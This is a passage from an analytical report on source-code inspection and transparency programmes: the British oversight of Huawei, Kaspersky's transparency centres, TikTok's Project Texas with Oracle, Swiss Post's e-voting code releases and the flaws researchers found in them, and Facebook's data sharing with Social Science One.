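Huawei accepted much of the criticism. After the 2018 report it said it was "grateful for this feedback" and promised to improve its engineering, according to ITPro's *UK gov*. It then announced a five-year, $2 billion programme to transform its software development. In 2019 the Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan, and the inspectors had found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had been through the programme. The Board also noted that Huawei had made similar promises since 2012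 without visible improvement.

The Board's limited powers help explain the result. The NCSC could demand repairs to equipment in Britain, but the faults came from Huawei's development process in China, which the Board had no authority to supervise. It also could not tell operators what to buy. Fixing faults for one country probably cost Huawei much less than changing how it wrote software for the world.

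Huawei responded to the 2021 report by stressing the "sustained progress" the Board had recorded and pointing out that no other supplier operated under such a centre. The second point matters because the Board measured Huawei against good industry practice but published no comparable inspection of Huawei's rivals, so readers cannot tell from the reports whether the rivals' equipment was any safer. A company that opens its code to serious inspection may therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

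The Board's "limited assurance" concerned only Britain's ability to manage the risks in the long term. The Board said its 2020 findings did not mean that networks had become more vulnerable. It could give even limited assurance largely because the inspectors had gained a fairly good understanding of Huawei's defects.

The findings did not by themselves lead the government to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the government still allowed operators to use Huawei equipment under restrictions. The United States then tightened sanctions that restricted Huawei's supply of components, and on 14 July the British government decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The Oversight Board had no part in that decision.

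The centre still mattered to the outcome. In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC called the centre a "fundamental component" of the arrangements with Huawei. Huawei had begun replacing American components, and the inspectors expected to need more time and skill to examine the redesigned products. The NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance for some of them. Losing the ability to inspect future equipment seems to have influenced the decision more than the hundreds of flaws found in existing equipment.

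### The centre after 2021

Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British company, the sanctions also applied to it and made some testing tools harder to obtain. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American sanctions list. The rules on independence stayed the same.

The Board's 2021 report was the last one the government published. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to shelve the next one. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* gave the same account, but both articles relied on a report in the Telegraph. It was unclear from either article whether the Board was still producing reports. The government was free to stop publishing them because the Board's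 terms of reference let the National Security Adviser decide who received the reports.

The government later ended the Board's work. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government said "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the Board. The centre itself seems to have survived. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a summary of official company filings, listed the centre's parent company as active in 2026, with accounts up to the end of 2024.

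Huawei equipment also remained in use. In October 2022 the government legally ordered operators to remove it in stages, with a final deadline at the end of 2027, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). The inspectors may still be sending their findings to the large operators. Smaller operators had less access, but a minister told Parliament in 2019 that they could consult the Board's yearly report (Parallel Parliament, *Huawei*, 2019). When publication stopped, they lost that source, and the public no longer had a regular account of whether Huawei's engineering had improved.

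In August 2026 the government proposed powers to ban suppliers from other critical sectors, including energy, water and health. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that ministers could forbid a company that receives an order from discussing it, and would not have to name the supplier publicly, unlike under the telecoms law used against Huawei.

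## Source-code centres at Kaspersky and TikTok

Kaspersky and TikTok also opened their source code to avoid losing a market, in both cases mainly the American one. Both products change almost continuously, so an inspector who approves the code has not seen what will run a few days later. Kaspersky can send customers' computers new rules for spotting suspicious files every day, and TikTok's engineers keep altering the software that chooses each user's videos.

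### Kaspersky's answer to the 2017 ban

The US government banned Kaspersky in 2017 over the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Kaspersky responded by promising an independent review of its source code by "an internationally recognized authority", Fortune reported. It also promised to have its internal processes reviewed and to open three centres, in the United States, Europe and Asia. In later summaries of the programme, Kaspersky mentions independent analysis of the code but does not name an authority that did it.

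The plan became the Global Transparency Initiative. Besides opening centres, Kaspersky moved the processing of suspicious files from many countries to Zurich, hired auditors, raised its payments for bug reports and began publishing counts of government requests for data. The first centre opened in Zurich in November 2018, and by the end of 2025 there were 13, according to *Scaling Security*, Kaspersky's sustainability report for 2024 and 2025.

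Kaspersky names its three kinds of visit after ski runs. On the "blue piste", staff explain how the company writes software and handles data, answer questions and demonstrate a code review. On the red piste, visitors examine the code behind a particular function. The black piste is the deepest review, but ME News' *Kaspersky introduces new Transparency Center format, opening two more facilities in Europe* describes even this as covering "the most critical parts" of the code.

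Kaspersky's terms are fairly generous on paper. Its *Five years of Transparency* (2023) extended source-code review from the best-known products to all those that run on customers' own machines. Visitors can also examine past updates and rebuild a program to compare it with the version on sale, a check that Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment could not complete for years. But visitors cannot alter anything, Kaspersky's experts assist them throughout, and the company may refuse a request on security grounds.

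In its description of the centres, Kaspersky welcomes regulators, corporate customers and partners. It mentions academics, journalists and independent security experts, who are the most likely to publish what they find, only as possible future guests. Kaspersky also excludes intelligence and police agencies that can carry out cyberattacks, which probably rules out some of the most skilled government reviewers.

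### How many visitors came

The public evidence of use comes from Kaspersky itself, and the company has not always described its counts in the same way.

| Period | What Kaspersky counted |
|---|---|
| 2018 to June 2022 | Over 25 visits, with code reviews "only occasionally" |
| 2018 to June 2023 | Briefings for nearly 60 parties |
| 2018 to end of 2023 | 60 "reviews" of products |
| 2022 and 2023 | 34 visits |
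| 2018 to end of 2025 | 67 visits |
| 2024 and 2025 | Seven reviews of products |

The figures are consistent if they all count visits. Subtracting the 34 visits of 2022 and 2023 from the 60 "reviews" leaves 26 for the earlier years, which roughly agrees with the "over 25" that Kaspersky reported in June 2022. Adding the seven reviews of 2024 and 2025 to the 60 gives 67. The 60 "reviews" therefore probably include many visits by people who came for a briefing and never read any code.

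If so, visits fell from 34 in two years to seven in the next two, although Kaspersky had more centres by then. At the end of 2023, Kaspersky was planning at least five visits for 2024 alone. A press release from Kaspersky (2026) is confusing because it lists 67 visits and seven product reviews "since the GTI's launch", which would mean that only seven product reviews had ever taken place. On either reading, all the centres together received fewer than ten visits a year.

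Corporate customers came most often, and they asked mainly about how Kaspersky manages data. The company adapted by offering only briefings (the "blue piste") at its centres in Rome and Utrecht, and it planned the same for the next three. The growing number of centres is therefore a poor measure of how much code visitors have read. Kaspersky did make more products available for review in 2023 because customers wanted to inspect more of them, but it reports no example of a fault that a visitor found.

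### Audits and payments for bug reports

Kaspersky also commissions audits, which are narrower than a code review. SOC 2 audits of its internal controls cover how it develops and releases its virus databases and whether anyone could change them without authorisation. Its certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, covers the systems that carry and store suspicious files. Kaspersky has passed both repeatedly. This is reasonable evidence that a hacker or rogue employee would struggle to tamper with an update, but a change ordered by Kaspersky's management would count as authorised and could pass every control.

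The bug bounty programme is open to independent researchers, who presumably test the finished products without seeing the source code. By the end of 2025 Kaspersky had paid $97,770 for 77 reports of minor vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,270 each. That total is less than the $100,000 it offers for a single flaw of the most serious kind. Still, Kaspersky says it fixed the reported flaws, so the programme, unlike the centres, has a documented effect.

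### Why the Commerce Department banned the software

The Commerce Department began reviewing Kaspersky after the Justice Department requested a review in August 2021. The Commerce Department sent the company a subpoena on 25 May 2022, three weeks before Kaspersky announced a centre in Woburn, Massachusetts. *Final Determination* (2024), published in June by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, banned new sales of Kaspersky's security software from 20 July and updates to existing copies from 29 September.

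The department considered whether Russia could use Kaspersky's products to harm the United States, not how well they caught viruses. Its case did not depend on finding malicious code. Kaspersky does much of its development in Russia, where the law requires it to help the security service, the FSB, on request. Kaspersky did not dispute that obligation.

Antivirus software makes such an obligation especially dangerous. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can reach everything on the machine. Kaspersky could send an update that installed malicious software. It could also change the indicators that decide which suspicious files go to its analysts, so that the program searched for sensitive documents instead.

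The department also described harm that a code inspection would not reveal. Kaspersky could delay protection against a new virus for certain customers, leaving them open to attack. It could also use information it gathers in its ordinary work to tell Russian hackers which devices ran vulnerable programs.

Careful reviewers could establish that one version of the software, and every update up to that date, contained no malicious code, but they could not rule out that the FSB would order Kaspersky to add some the next day. They might catch a malicious update afterwards, since Kaspersky lets visitors examine past updates, and the risk of discovery gives the company a reason not to cooperate willingly. That risk would do less to deter a government that could compel the company and did not mind ruining its business.

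The initiative's reports on government requests have a similar weakness, because a company under a secret order might not be allowed to include it. Kaspersky counted 37 requests from six countries in the second half of 2022 and said it had rejected at least 35 per cent of them.

Kaspersky proposed changes to its American staff and operations, along with technical safeguards. The department replied that employees abroad, including in Russia, would keep their technical access, and that Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal data policies at any time. The department withheld the appendix containing its detailed answer because it included confidential business information. The government's own scrutiny therefore fails the publication test on this point, since outsiders know that the department rejected the safeguards but not exactly what Kaspersky had offered or why each measure fell short.

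Kaspersky continued the programme after the ban. Its latest list of centres omits Woburn, but the company opened centres in Istanbul, Bogotá and Seoul in 2024 and 2025. It also reported that its revenue grew by 4 per cent in 2025.

### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company legally required to help China's intelligence services. American officials feared that China could obtain data about TikTok's users or influence which videos users saw. TikTok hoped to avoid a ban or a forced sale with a plan called Project Texas, under which a separate American subsidiary would handle the most sensitive work.

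TikTok set up the subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, in July 2022. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's board, but the government committee that reviews foreign investments would vet the members, and the board would report to that committee instead of to ByteDance. The American software company Oracle would watch the data going in and out.

Oracle would also review the code. TikTok testified to Maryland's legislature that no code would run in the protected environment until Oracle had inspected it, and that Oracle would build the app and deliver it to the app stores. This arrangement deals with the match test because a reviewer who builds the product does not have to prove afterwards that it came from the code they inspected. But TikTok said that the review could be by "technology or human review", so some code might be checked only by an automated scan.

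Oracle's analysts began work in early 2023 at a centre in Columbia, Maryland. TikTok's *Facts Matter* (2025) reports that the company later added four centres in the United States, Britain and Australia, and that over 100 analysts were reviewing code full time. TikTok also appointed outside security inspectors to test the service continuously. The service consisted of hundreds of thousands of small connected programs, according to HaystackID's *TikTok U.S. Data Security Names Independent Security Inspectors*.

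If TikTok's numbers are right, Project Texas passed the test of use far more convincingly than Kaspersky's centres did. It did worse on publication, because TikTok's account includes no faults Oracle found or changes it demanded. Oracle's independence is also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) notes that the two companies had spent several years and billions of dollars on their partnership, so Oracle had a strong commercial interest in TikTok's survival in America.

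### Two billion lines of code

According to TikTok, a Treasury official said in March 2023 that senior officials considered the company's draft agreement insufficient and wanted ByteDance to sell and the source code moved out of China (Arab News' *TikTok accuses federal agency of ‘political demagoguery’ in legal challenge*). In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American operations, and TikTok sued.

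The Justice Department replied in July 2024 with a declaration from one of its officials, David Newman. Markey (2026), a letter from the Democratic senator Edward Markey, cites two figures from the declaration: an estimated two billion lines of TikTok code, about 20 times as many as Microsoft showed governments in its programme, and Oracle's estimate that reviewing the code would take three years.

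Even at 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need two million hours, or about 1,000 working years, to read two billion lines. Finishing in three years, as Oracle estimated, would therefore take more than 300 people or a lot of help from automated tools.

Changes to the code make the review take longer. Suppose the reviewers would need three years if the code did not change, which means reading about 13 million lines a week. If engineers add or rewrite half that many lines each week, about a third of 1 per cent of the total, the reviewers must spend half their time on new material, and the first full pass takes six years. If engineers change 13 million lines a week, the reviewers never finish the first pass.

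This calculation is somewhat unfair to TikTok, because reviewers need not treat every line alike. They could start with the code that recommends videos or handles personal data, read it in full once, and then read only the changes. Scanning tools could do the routine checks. A team could therefore keep up with the most dangerous parts of the system even if it never finished the rest.

Newman also argued that a source-code review could not establish that TikTok would use its features for harmless commercial purposes, an objection that would apply even to a small program. A recommendation system has to promote some videos over others, and an instruction to promote a topic may look the same whether an advertiser or a government wanted it. Such systems also learn from users' behaviour, so reviewers who read only the code would miss much of what determines the results.

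TikTok defended the arrangement by pointing to its full-time analysts and to Oracle's two years of uninterrupted access. The government thought there was too much code to inspect, but TikTok used the size of the code as an argument against the law, saying it was technologically impossible to separate it all from ByteDance.

The courts upheld the law without settling the technical dispute. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 6 December 2024, in an opinion that TikTok included in its *Appendix to SCOTUS Application for Injunction* (2024). It accepted the government's assessment that it could not adequately monitor whether TikTok kept its promises. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2025 and did not require the government to try TikTok's plan first. Both courts gave the government considerable latitude, so their rulings are weak evidence about whether Oracle's reviewers could have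 detected manipulation.

### Oracle's role since the sale

After President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law, a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45 per cent, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). Oracle therefore owns part of the company whose code it helps to check.

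Oracle's role in checking the code may also have shrunk. Under Project Texas, TikTok said Oracle would inspect all the code. In an announcement on Silver Lake's website, the joint venture said it would review the code itself, "assisted by" Oracle as its "Trusted Security Partner". ByteDance still licenses the recommendation algorithm to the joint venture, which planned to retrain and review it only after receiving it (Quartz, 2026).

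Markey wrote to both companies on 29 May 2026. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would stay involved, and whether the joint venture had finished reviewing the original code. He also asked how it would check updates, which parts of the algorithm it would retrain, and what data would flow back to ByteDance. In the letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) asked whether its employees would read any source code, and said Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. He gave both companies until 18 June to answer in writing, and neither seems to have published its answers.

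Markey also described how ByteDance could exploit the time that a review takes by hiding a malicious change in an urgent security update. The joint venture would have to either install the update before reviewing it properly or leave users exposed during the review. Automatic scanning would shorten the delay, but it might miss a subtle change to the recommendations.

In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices did not cover the new version. It reasoned that ByteDance no longer had a controlling stake, and that the joint venture was retraining the algorithm and protecting American data. Its main evidence for these safeguards was a letter from the joint venture's general counsel. The letter mentioned audits by outside security experts, but the opinion cites no audit results or completed code review. The office accepted that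 its interpretation would be open to question if the facts turned out differently. On 10 August the White House budget director told federal agencies that they could use TikTok on government devices (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

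## Swiss Post's voting software under restricted and open terms

Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, has released the code of its internet voting system under two different sets of terms. The first, in February 2019, barred sharing and delayed the publication of flaws. Since early 2021, Swiss Post has let anyone download, share and criticise the code. The system's owner and purpose stayed the same, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

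The pressure on Swiss Post in 2019 came more from the state than from competition. Swiss cantons choose their own voting systems but need federal permission to use them. Federal law requires a provider to have its system certified and to disclose the source code before first use, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*. The canton of Geneva, which ran the only rival system, announced in November 2018 that it would close that system by February 2020, according to the Chancellery's final report on the test, *Vote électronique* (2019).

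Swiss Post's existing system was certified for up to half of the voters. The new version, built by the Spanish company Scytl, was meant for all of them. The law set some of the terms on which the owner had to publish the code. The Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting, quoted in *How not to prove your election outcome* by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, required code that was "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet" and entitled anyone to examine, modify and run it, and to publish studies of it.

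### The agreement of 2019

Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement* took effect with the release on 7 February. People who accepted it could change and run the code, whereas most governments in Microsoft's programme could only view it. But Swiss Post required each person to register individually and logged their access. Only private individuals could join, and the agreement expressly excluded anyone acting as an employee or official, so on a strict reading, a university cryptographer could not take part in a professional capacity.

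Participants could not share the code. They had to report every flaw confidentially, and Swiss Post and Scytl alone decided which ones needed correcting. Participants also promised not to do anything intended to harm either company's reputation.

The 45-day delay ran from the last message the two sides had exchanged about the flaw, so each new message restarted it. If a researcher reported a flaw on 1 March and Swiss Post sent a question on 10 April, the earliest publication date moved from mid-April to 25 May. The owners could also set a longer period whenever they wished, so a researcher who signed had no guaranteed publication date.

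A delay is usually justified as protecting users from an unrepaired flaw, but that reason was weaker here because no canton had yet used the new version in a real vote. Critics argued that the terms broke the ordinance and that the code was hard to read and poorly documented. In March, the Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) called on Swiss Post to "review and adapt" its conditions.

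### How votes could change while the proof still passed

Before officials count electronic votes, they have to separate each vote from the voter's identity. In Swiss Post's system, four servers did this in turn, each shuffling and re-encrypting the encrypted votes. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each had to produce a mathematical proof that it had output the same votes it received.

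The proof relied on commitments. In a commitment, the server fixes a number without revealing it and must not be able to change it later. To commit to a number *a*, the server picks a random number *r* to hide it and publishes the remainder when *g*ᵃ × *h*ʳ is divided by a fixed number.

Suppose the fixed number is 23, *g* is 2 and *h* is 8. Committing to 4 with the random number 5 gives 2⁴ × 8⁵ = 524,288, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Committing to 1 with the random number 6 gives 2¹ × 8⁶, which is the same number and so leaves the same remainder. A server that published 3 could therefore claim later that it had committed to either 4 or 1.

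This works because 8 is 2³. The commitment equals 2 raised to the power *a* + 3*r*, so anyone who knows the secret exponent, 3, can lower *a* by 3, raise *r* by 1 and get the same result. Anyone can work out the exponent when the numbers are this small, but the real system used a number of more than 600 digits, from which nobody could feasibly do so. The server can't change the value it committed to as long as it doesn't know the exponent either.

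*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that Scytl's code had each server generate its own values by choosing a random exponent and raising *g* to that power. The server therefore knew the exponent, a secret that cryptographers call a trapdoor. The proof was secure only if the server erased the exponent, and auditors could not check whether it had. The usual remedy is to derive the values from a public formula, so that everyone can see that nobody chose the exponent.

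Lewis and colleagues described two ways to exploit the trapdoor. In one, the first server learns the random numbers that some voters' devices used to encrypt their votes, perhaps through malware, and replaces those votes. In the other, the last server needs no leaked information, but the election's settings must have a particular form. The team published example proofs that passed verification even though the votes had changed. They found no sign that anyone had put the trapdoor there deliberately.

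Swiss Post accepted the finding but played down the danger. It wrote in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. This fairly describes how hard the attack would be for an outsider, but the proof existed largely to catch insiders, since the ordinance required the result to be verifiable as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

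The team soon found two more serious flaws, both caused by the same mistake. A sound proof of this type includes a test value calculated from everything the prover is asserting. Scytl's code left some of those assertions out of the calculation, so a dishonest prover could complete the proof first and choose afterwards what it proved. A dishonest server could use this to turn a valid vote into nonsense during decryption. Haines and colleagues thought officials would probably notice the spoiled votes but would struggle to find the cause.

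The mistake also affected the paper codes that voters use to check their votes. Malicious software on a voter's computer could submit an invalid vote while the voter saw all the right codes. The older system, which four cantons had been using since 2016, had the same flaw. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation, saying that invalid votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box.

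### What certification and the hacking test missed

The new system had already passed certification when Swiss Post released it. Swiss Post admitted that the trapdoor error had first been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl later said the program already contained code for generating the values safely. Haines and colleagues replied that the program was so convoluted that, as far as they knew, none of the official auditors had noticed it wasn't using that code.

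Researchers at the Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote in SocietyByte's *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post’s e-voting system* that the serious flaws were already apparent in the specification, the document describing how the system should work. Reviewers did not need the program to see them, so releasing design documents can matter as much as releasing code.

Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March 2019. Its announcement of the results, Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), said around 3,200 international experts had "inflicted targeted attacks". The official figures are more modest:

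| Stage of the 2019 hacking test | Number |
|---|---|
| People who registered | 3,186 |
| People or teams who logged in | 1,090 |
| People who obtained test voting cards | 822 |
| People who submitted a report | 80 |
| Reports submitted | 173 |
| Reports confirmed, all minor | 16 |

Nobody broke into the system or altered a vote during the test. The rules excluded attacks on voters' devices, the cantons' systems and the printers, and Swiss Post paid out only CHF 2,000 in total. The test gave some evidence that outsiders would struggle to break in, but it was badly suited to finding flaws that someone already inside could exploit. The Bundeskanzlei concluded that the most valuable reports had come from people reading the code, and suggested considering rewards for such reports in future.

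### Who found the flaws, and on what terms

Lewis, Pereira and Teague never signed the agreement. Lewis told PortSwigger (*Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*) that accepting it would have been "unethical" because the public had a right to know about critical problems in its voting system. The team worked from copies circulating online, which researchers with official access confirmed were genuine. Swiss Post (2019) disputed in a blog post that the code had been "leaked".

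On 22 February Scytl (2019) announced that it would answer only comments made through the official channel, and blamed outside criticism mainly on "misunderstandings". It also said nobody had found a vulnerability in the cryptographic protocols, but the trapdoor became public 18 days later.

Although the team refused to sign the agreement, it set a publication timetable with Swiss Post and the Chancellery. When the finding came out on 12 March, 33 days after the release, Swiss Post said Scytl had already made the correction. Under the agreement, even someone who reported the trapdoor on the first day would have had to wait until 24 March to publish, unless the owners agreed to a shorter period.

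Thomas Haines, then in Norway, and Rolf Haenni of the Bern group also found the trapdoor independently. If they had signed the agreement, it deterred one team but did not prevent skilled review; if not, everyone known to have found the trapdoor worked outside the agreement.

Haines probably had not enrolled officially. The paper he later wrote with Lewis's team says its authors did not officially enrol and used an unofficial copy. But the same passage appears in the team's first report, which Haines did not co-write, so it may not describe how he made his own discovery.

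It is unclear whether the 45-day rule bound Haenni. He published his analysis that March, which may suggest that it did not, but Swiss Post could shorten the wait and had itself announced the flaw on 12 March. His group's remark about the specification doesn't settle this either, because Haines and colleagues wrote that the specification came under the same agreement as the code.

Scytl said hundreds of people had accepted the terms, and by late March Swiss Post had counted 84 reports on the source code. It accepted 28, including 25 suggestions for improvement and three critical findings. PortSwigger credited all three critical findings to Lewis's team. The terms therefore did not stop people from examining the code, but the public record does not link any critical finding to a person known to have accepted them.

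The trapdoor had three independent finders, so it would probably have come out even if Lewis's team had never obtained the code. But the published accounts mention no one else finding the flaw in the system already in use. Without the unofficial copies, four cantons might have used that system again in May 2019 with nobody aware of the flaw.

### What changed after the findings

Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May 2019 because of that flaw. It hoped to return for the federal elections in October, but no version of the system ran then. In June the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, put off making electronic voting a regular option, citing the researchers' disclosures, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*. Open Privacy, where Lewis worked, received CHF 2,500 as a share of a bounty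 from Swiss Post, even though the team had refused the terms.

The findings also helped voters in Australia. New South Wales was using Scytl software with one of the flaws in an election, and Scytl issued an emergency patch during voting. The state's code was not then open to public review, and Haines and colleagues thought the weakness would probably have gone unnoticed there without the Swiss release. If the researchers had signed an agreement that let Scytl set the publication date, state officials would have depended on Scytl to warn them.

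The Federal Chancellery began a review of its certification procedures. Within months, it had also commissioned studies of the older system from Haenni's group and from Teague and Pereira, as its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* records. These researchers were among the system's sharpest critics.

### The open terms since 2021

In spring 2020 Swiss Post bought the rights to the code from Scytl and began developing the system itself. It started publishing the new version in early 2021, on terms set out in its *FAQ* and reporting rules.

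| | 2019 agreement | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Individuals who register | Anyone, without registering |
| Copying | No sharing | Sharing and modification allowed |
| Reports | All confidential | Confidential if the flaw is high or critical |
| Publication | 45 days after the last message, or longer if the owners wish | Wait of up to 90 days for high or critical flaws |
| Rewards | CHF 100 to 50,000, for the hacking test | €100 to €230,000 for confirmed flaws |

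The new waiting period can be twice as long as the old one, but it has a fixed limit, covers only the most serious flaws, and ends early if Swiss Post finishes its analysis. Researchers can therefore plan to publish. Swiss Post also publishes every confirmed finding, so later reviewers can build on earlier work. In 2019, people had to register even to read the technical descriptions of source-code flaws.

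Only some of the code, including the cryptographic library and the verification software, has a full open-source licence. Swiss Post addresses the match test with what it calls a "trusted build", a supervised procedure meant to ensure that the running program comes from the code that reviewers have checked. Cantons can also check the votes themselves with the verification software. If that software is sound, it should expose tampering even when the program on the servers differs from the published one.

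By 20 June 2024, Swiss Post had received 344 reports and paid €193,950 in rewards. It rated five findings as high severity and none as critical. Many later reports were of little use. Of the 103 submitted between July and September 2025, Swiss Post and its partner rejected 84 and were still reviewing 14. The other five described minor faults and helped earn their finders a total of €4,500, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025).

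A public hacking test in July 2026 produced 85 reports and six confirmed findings, for which Swiss Post paid about CHF 38,000. *Hacker test passed*, Dauner's (2026) report for Swiss Post, states that the most serious finding could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes. Swiss Post counted visits from 5,479 internet addresses, about twice as many as in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how many people worked seriously on the system. Swiss Post also let 20 selected testers examine the system in greater detail, and they may have mattered more.

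### Examinations paid for by the state

From 2021 the Chancellery also hired experts, including Haines, Pereira and Teague, to examine the redesigned system. In their *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (2022), the three described ways to attack both vote secrecy and the checks that voters rely on, and warned that reviewers would need at least as much time again. They regarded it as progress that clearer documents had exposed many existing problems.

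Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found another attack on the redesigned system that would let dishonest authorities learn, without being detected, how chosen voters had voted. These attacks make the figure of zero critical findings less reassuring. Swiss Post itself decides how severe a report is, and its total may not include everything the hired experts found.

In March 2023 the Federal Council allowed three cantons, Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen and Thurgau, to use the system in trials. The examinations continued, and in *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System*, Haenni, Koenig and Locher (2026) recorded 27 new issues from their work on the 2025 releases. They praised Swiss Post's "great efforts" on the basic cryptographic components and listed 106 issues as resolved, but another 62 from their 2024 examination were still waiting for planned changes. Swiss Post intends to address most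 of the backlog through a completely redesigned protocol, due in 2026 or 2027.

Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tested version 1.5.2.2 for the Chancellery with full access to the code, the documents and a test system. It reported two weaknesses, one of them a missing access control. The Chancellery chose and paid these reviewers, and it publishes the experts' reports, so Swiss Post could not suppress an unwelcome result.

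### How much the terms explain

Swiss Post received reports on its code more often under the restricted terms of 2019 than under the later open programme. In 2019 it received 84 reports in under eight weeks, or more than ten a week, while the open programme averaged about two a week up to June 2024. The earlier release benefited from novelty and a public row, and the Bundeskanzlei suspected that press coverage of the hacking test had drawn more people to the code.

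The fall from three critical findings to none is just as hard to interpret. Swiss Post had corrected the known flaws and rewritten much of the system, including all the shuffling algorithms, so reviewers probably had fewer serious flaws to find. Larger rewards gave people a new reason to look. The hired experts had time, money and direct contact with the developers, and would presumably have found many of the same problems under a confidentiality agreement.

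The behaviour of particular researchers is better evidence. Haines, Pereira and Teague, who had not enrolled under the 2019 terms, took part under the open ones. In March 2021, before the Chancellery hired them for the new examination, they reported a weakness in how the system checked digital signatures. They discussed it with Swiss Post on a public page. Money from that contract cannot explain why they reported the weakness, although the redesign and the state's new interest in their advice may have encouraged them.

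## Social media data and code opened to researchers

Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish its code and gave anyone the right to examine it. Social media researchers had no comparable right until the European Union created one, and for several years they could use only what the platforms chose to give them.

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Legislators in America and Europe threatened regulation. They wanted Facebook to protect its users' data better, but also to let outsiders study the platform's effect on elections. These demands conflicted, because Cambridge Analytica had got its data from an academic who collected it through an app that Facebook allowed.

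### Facebook's data for Social Science One

In April 2018 Facebook promised to share data with academics through a new organisation, Social Science One, led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily. Under the agreements, Social Science One could decide which datasets were useful and ethical to study, while Facebook's lawyers decided what privacy law permitted. Eight foundations supported the research. The Social Science Research Council (2019) organised independent reviews of dozens of proposals, so Facebook did not choose the researchers, although it did prepare the data.

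Preparing the data took much longer than expected. According to Poynter (2019), the funders threatened to end the project if Facebook did not deliver the data by 30 September 2019. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that close to 20 employees were working on the project and that the technical problems had been harder than anticipated. In the meantime, it released a less detailed dataset of about 32 million web links, which showed little more than how often people had publicly shared each one.

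The funders then left. A joint statement by Social Science One and Facebook called this the end of a "planned one year term". That may be true, but the deadline suggests frustration also played a part. That December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) said Facebook had still not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

Researchers received the full dataset in early 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, according to King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. For each link, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning.

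Facebook had added random noise to these numbers, a method called differential privacy, which prevents anyone from working out whether a particular person is in the data. That is a real danger when a count covers only a few people. Suppose the noise typically shifts each count by about 20. A link with 10,000 clicks looks almost unchanged, but a small group with 15 clicks might appear to have 35, or minus 5. Adding groups together recovers some accuracy because the random errors partly cancel out. A hundred such groups have 1,500 clicks in total, with a typical error of only 200 (20 times the square root of 100). Researchers could therefore still study broad patterns, but the noise hid much of what small groups did.

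### The missing half of American users

Facebook had also mistakenly excluded from the American data everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its users in the country. Averaging could not correct this error. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed it after researchers had used the data for about two years. The missing users were probably less polarised than the rest, so studies could have exaggerated how much political misinformation ordinary Americans read and shared.

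Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published figures on its most popular content, according to the journalist Andrew Feinberg. If a public report gives a link 40 million views and the dataset gives it 20 million, noise of a few thousand cannot explain the gap.

Before that report appeared in August 2021, outsiders had little to compare the data with. Facebook had supplied only totals, so they could not count the users or inspect the underlying records. The noise could explain small discrepancies, and the dataset looked complete, with plausible figures for every link and political group. Giglietto needed a second source, which also came from Facebook.

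Some researchers could recheck their work only with the company's help. One team had just published *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, a study of the same data. According to an addendum to the paper, the team accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnership team to find out how the error affected its results. Another researcher, Buntain, said in the newspaper's report that academics "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data". Persily, who had by then left as co-chair, called the error "a friggin' outrage" and said it showed the need for government regulation, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

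### The study of the 2020 American election

For the 2020 election, Facebook (now Meta) tried cooperating more closely with outside academics. They and the company's own researchers designed experiments on users who had agreed to take part.

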